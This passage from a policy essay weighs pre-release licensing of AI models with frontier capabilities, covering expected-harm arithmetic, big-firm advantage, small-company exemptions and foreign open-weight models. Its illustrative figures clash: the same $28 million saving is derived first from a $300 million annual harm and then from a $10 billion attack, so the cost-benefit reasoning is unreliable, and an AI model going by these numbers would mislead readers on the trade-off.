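Every week of review delays a useful model for people who would benefit from it, including defenders who need it to find flaws. The earlier invented figures help show when the delay is worthwhile. Suppose that the model with failed safeguards would add $300 million of expected harm a year, that a proper repair would reduce this to $80 million, and that the company says it has made the repair. If one in four such repairs does not work, and nobody would otherwise notice for six months, checking the repair before release prevents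 about $28 million of expected harm.

If a successful attack would do $10 billion of damage, a review before release prevents about $28 million of damage. Keeping a popular model off the market for a month could easily cost its users more than that, so the review would be worth it if it took two or three days but not if it took a month. If a successful attack would instead do $1 trillion of damage, as a new pandemic might, the same review prevents about $2.8 billion, and even a month's wait seems worthwhile. Licences therefore make much more sense for the upper biology thresholds, which concern new weapons, than for every model that can help a novice.

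A regulator can also shorten the wait by starting its evaluation early. SAFE's evaluators would already know a model from its internal use by the time the company wanted to sell it.

### Large firms, foreign models and open weights

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models in 2023. A leading company has an obvious reason to favour a rule that newcomers would struggle to meet. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 20% for one that earns $50 million.

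California exempts companies with low revenue from its main duties. Such an exemption spares small firms this cost but can leave a dangerous model uncovered. It would be better to base coverage on what a model can do, and to have the government run and pay for the expensive tests. A start-up would then pay almost nothing unless its model was dangerous, in which case it would have to meet the same standard as Google.

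American law also cannot stop a foreign company from publishing a model's weights. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so if a licence kept an American model off the market for a year, attackers might just use a Chinese one. Cantwell's standards would cover open-source models, and Congress could bar American cloud companies from hosting models that fail them. Neither measure would affect someone who runs a downloaded copy at home.

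This objection is much stronger against a permanent ban than against a test before release. Most American models would pass, either immediately or after a repair, and the delay would be days or weeks. The test matters even more for a developer that plans to publish its model's weights, because a mistake found afterwards stays in every copy. Microsoft wants governments to accept each other's tests where the methods are equivalent, so that a foreign developer could pass once for several markets. That gives companies that want to sell abroad a reason to cooperate, but not a developer that gives its model away and has no foreign sales to lose.
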